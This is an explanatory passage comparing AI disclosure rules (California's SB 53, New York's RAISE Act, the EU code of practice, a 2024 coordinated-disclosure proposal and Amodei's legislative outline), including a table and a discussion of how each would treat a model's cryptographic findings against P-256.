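Few laws require a company to disclose to anyone a dangerous ability in a model it hasn't released. California's SB 53 comes closest, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mainly concerns models that companies sell. Two proposals go further. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) adapts the software industry's disclosure practices to AI abilities that can be used for good or harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*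 (November 2026).

| | Who must report | What about | To whom | What the public learns | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious safety incidents, and for large companies, risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Companies' safety plans, reports on released models, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | In force since January 2026 |
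| RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Companies' safety plans and the office's yearly report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code | Companies that sign it and sell the most capable models in Europe | Safety plans, each model's risks, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where these help to reduce risk | Voluntary, but the law behind it is binding |
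| 2024 proposal | Developers and others who find a dangerous ability | Evidence of the ability | A government clearinghouse, which alerts defenders | Nothing automatically | Not law |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier laboratories | Risk assessments and the results of outside tests | Government and evaluators, some inside the laboratories | Depends on the final rules | Not law |

California's SB 53 requires a developer with revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This applies even to models the developer never releases. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers, for example, expert help with biological weapons, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A mathematician using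 a model to find a weakness in P-256 fits neither example, so SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to report the cryptographic findings to the state.

The law also protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company. It doesn't cover talking to a reporter, as Mills's sources did.

In Europe, a company that intends to sell a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will exceed a set amount of computing, so officials may hear of the model before release. They can then demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines. These rules largely don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. If the laboratories kept their strongest models to themselves, officials could learn less about them than about the weaker ones on sale.

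The 2024 proposal best matches what happened with cryptography. Under it, the person who finds the ability reports it to a government coordinator, who passes it to the agencies and companies able to respond. The laboratories seem to have done roughly this on their own initiative, or under promises they made to the White House. However, a coordinator can reach only the defenders on its list. The NSA could brief Cloudflare, but it could hardly brief every maintainer of a small program that uses P-256 without the secret getting out.

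Amodei's outline would do more about internal models than any law now in force. It would let the government block risky training and add a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Evaluators inside the laboratories could see an ability before the company decided whether to disclose it. The public would then depend less on the company's honesty, provided that the evaluators could warn people outside. Under SB 53, Californians will get the state's first summary of safety incidents in 2027, with the companies' names removed.
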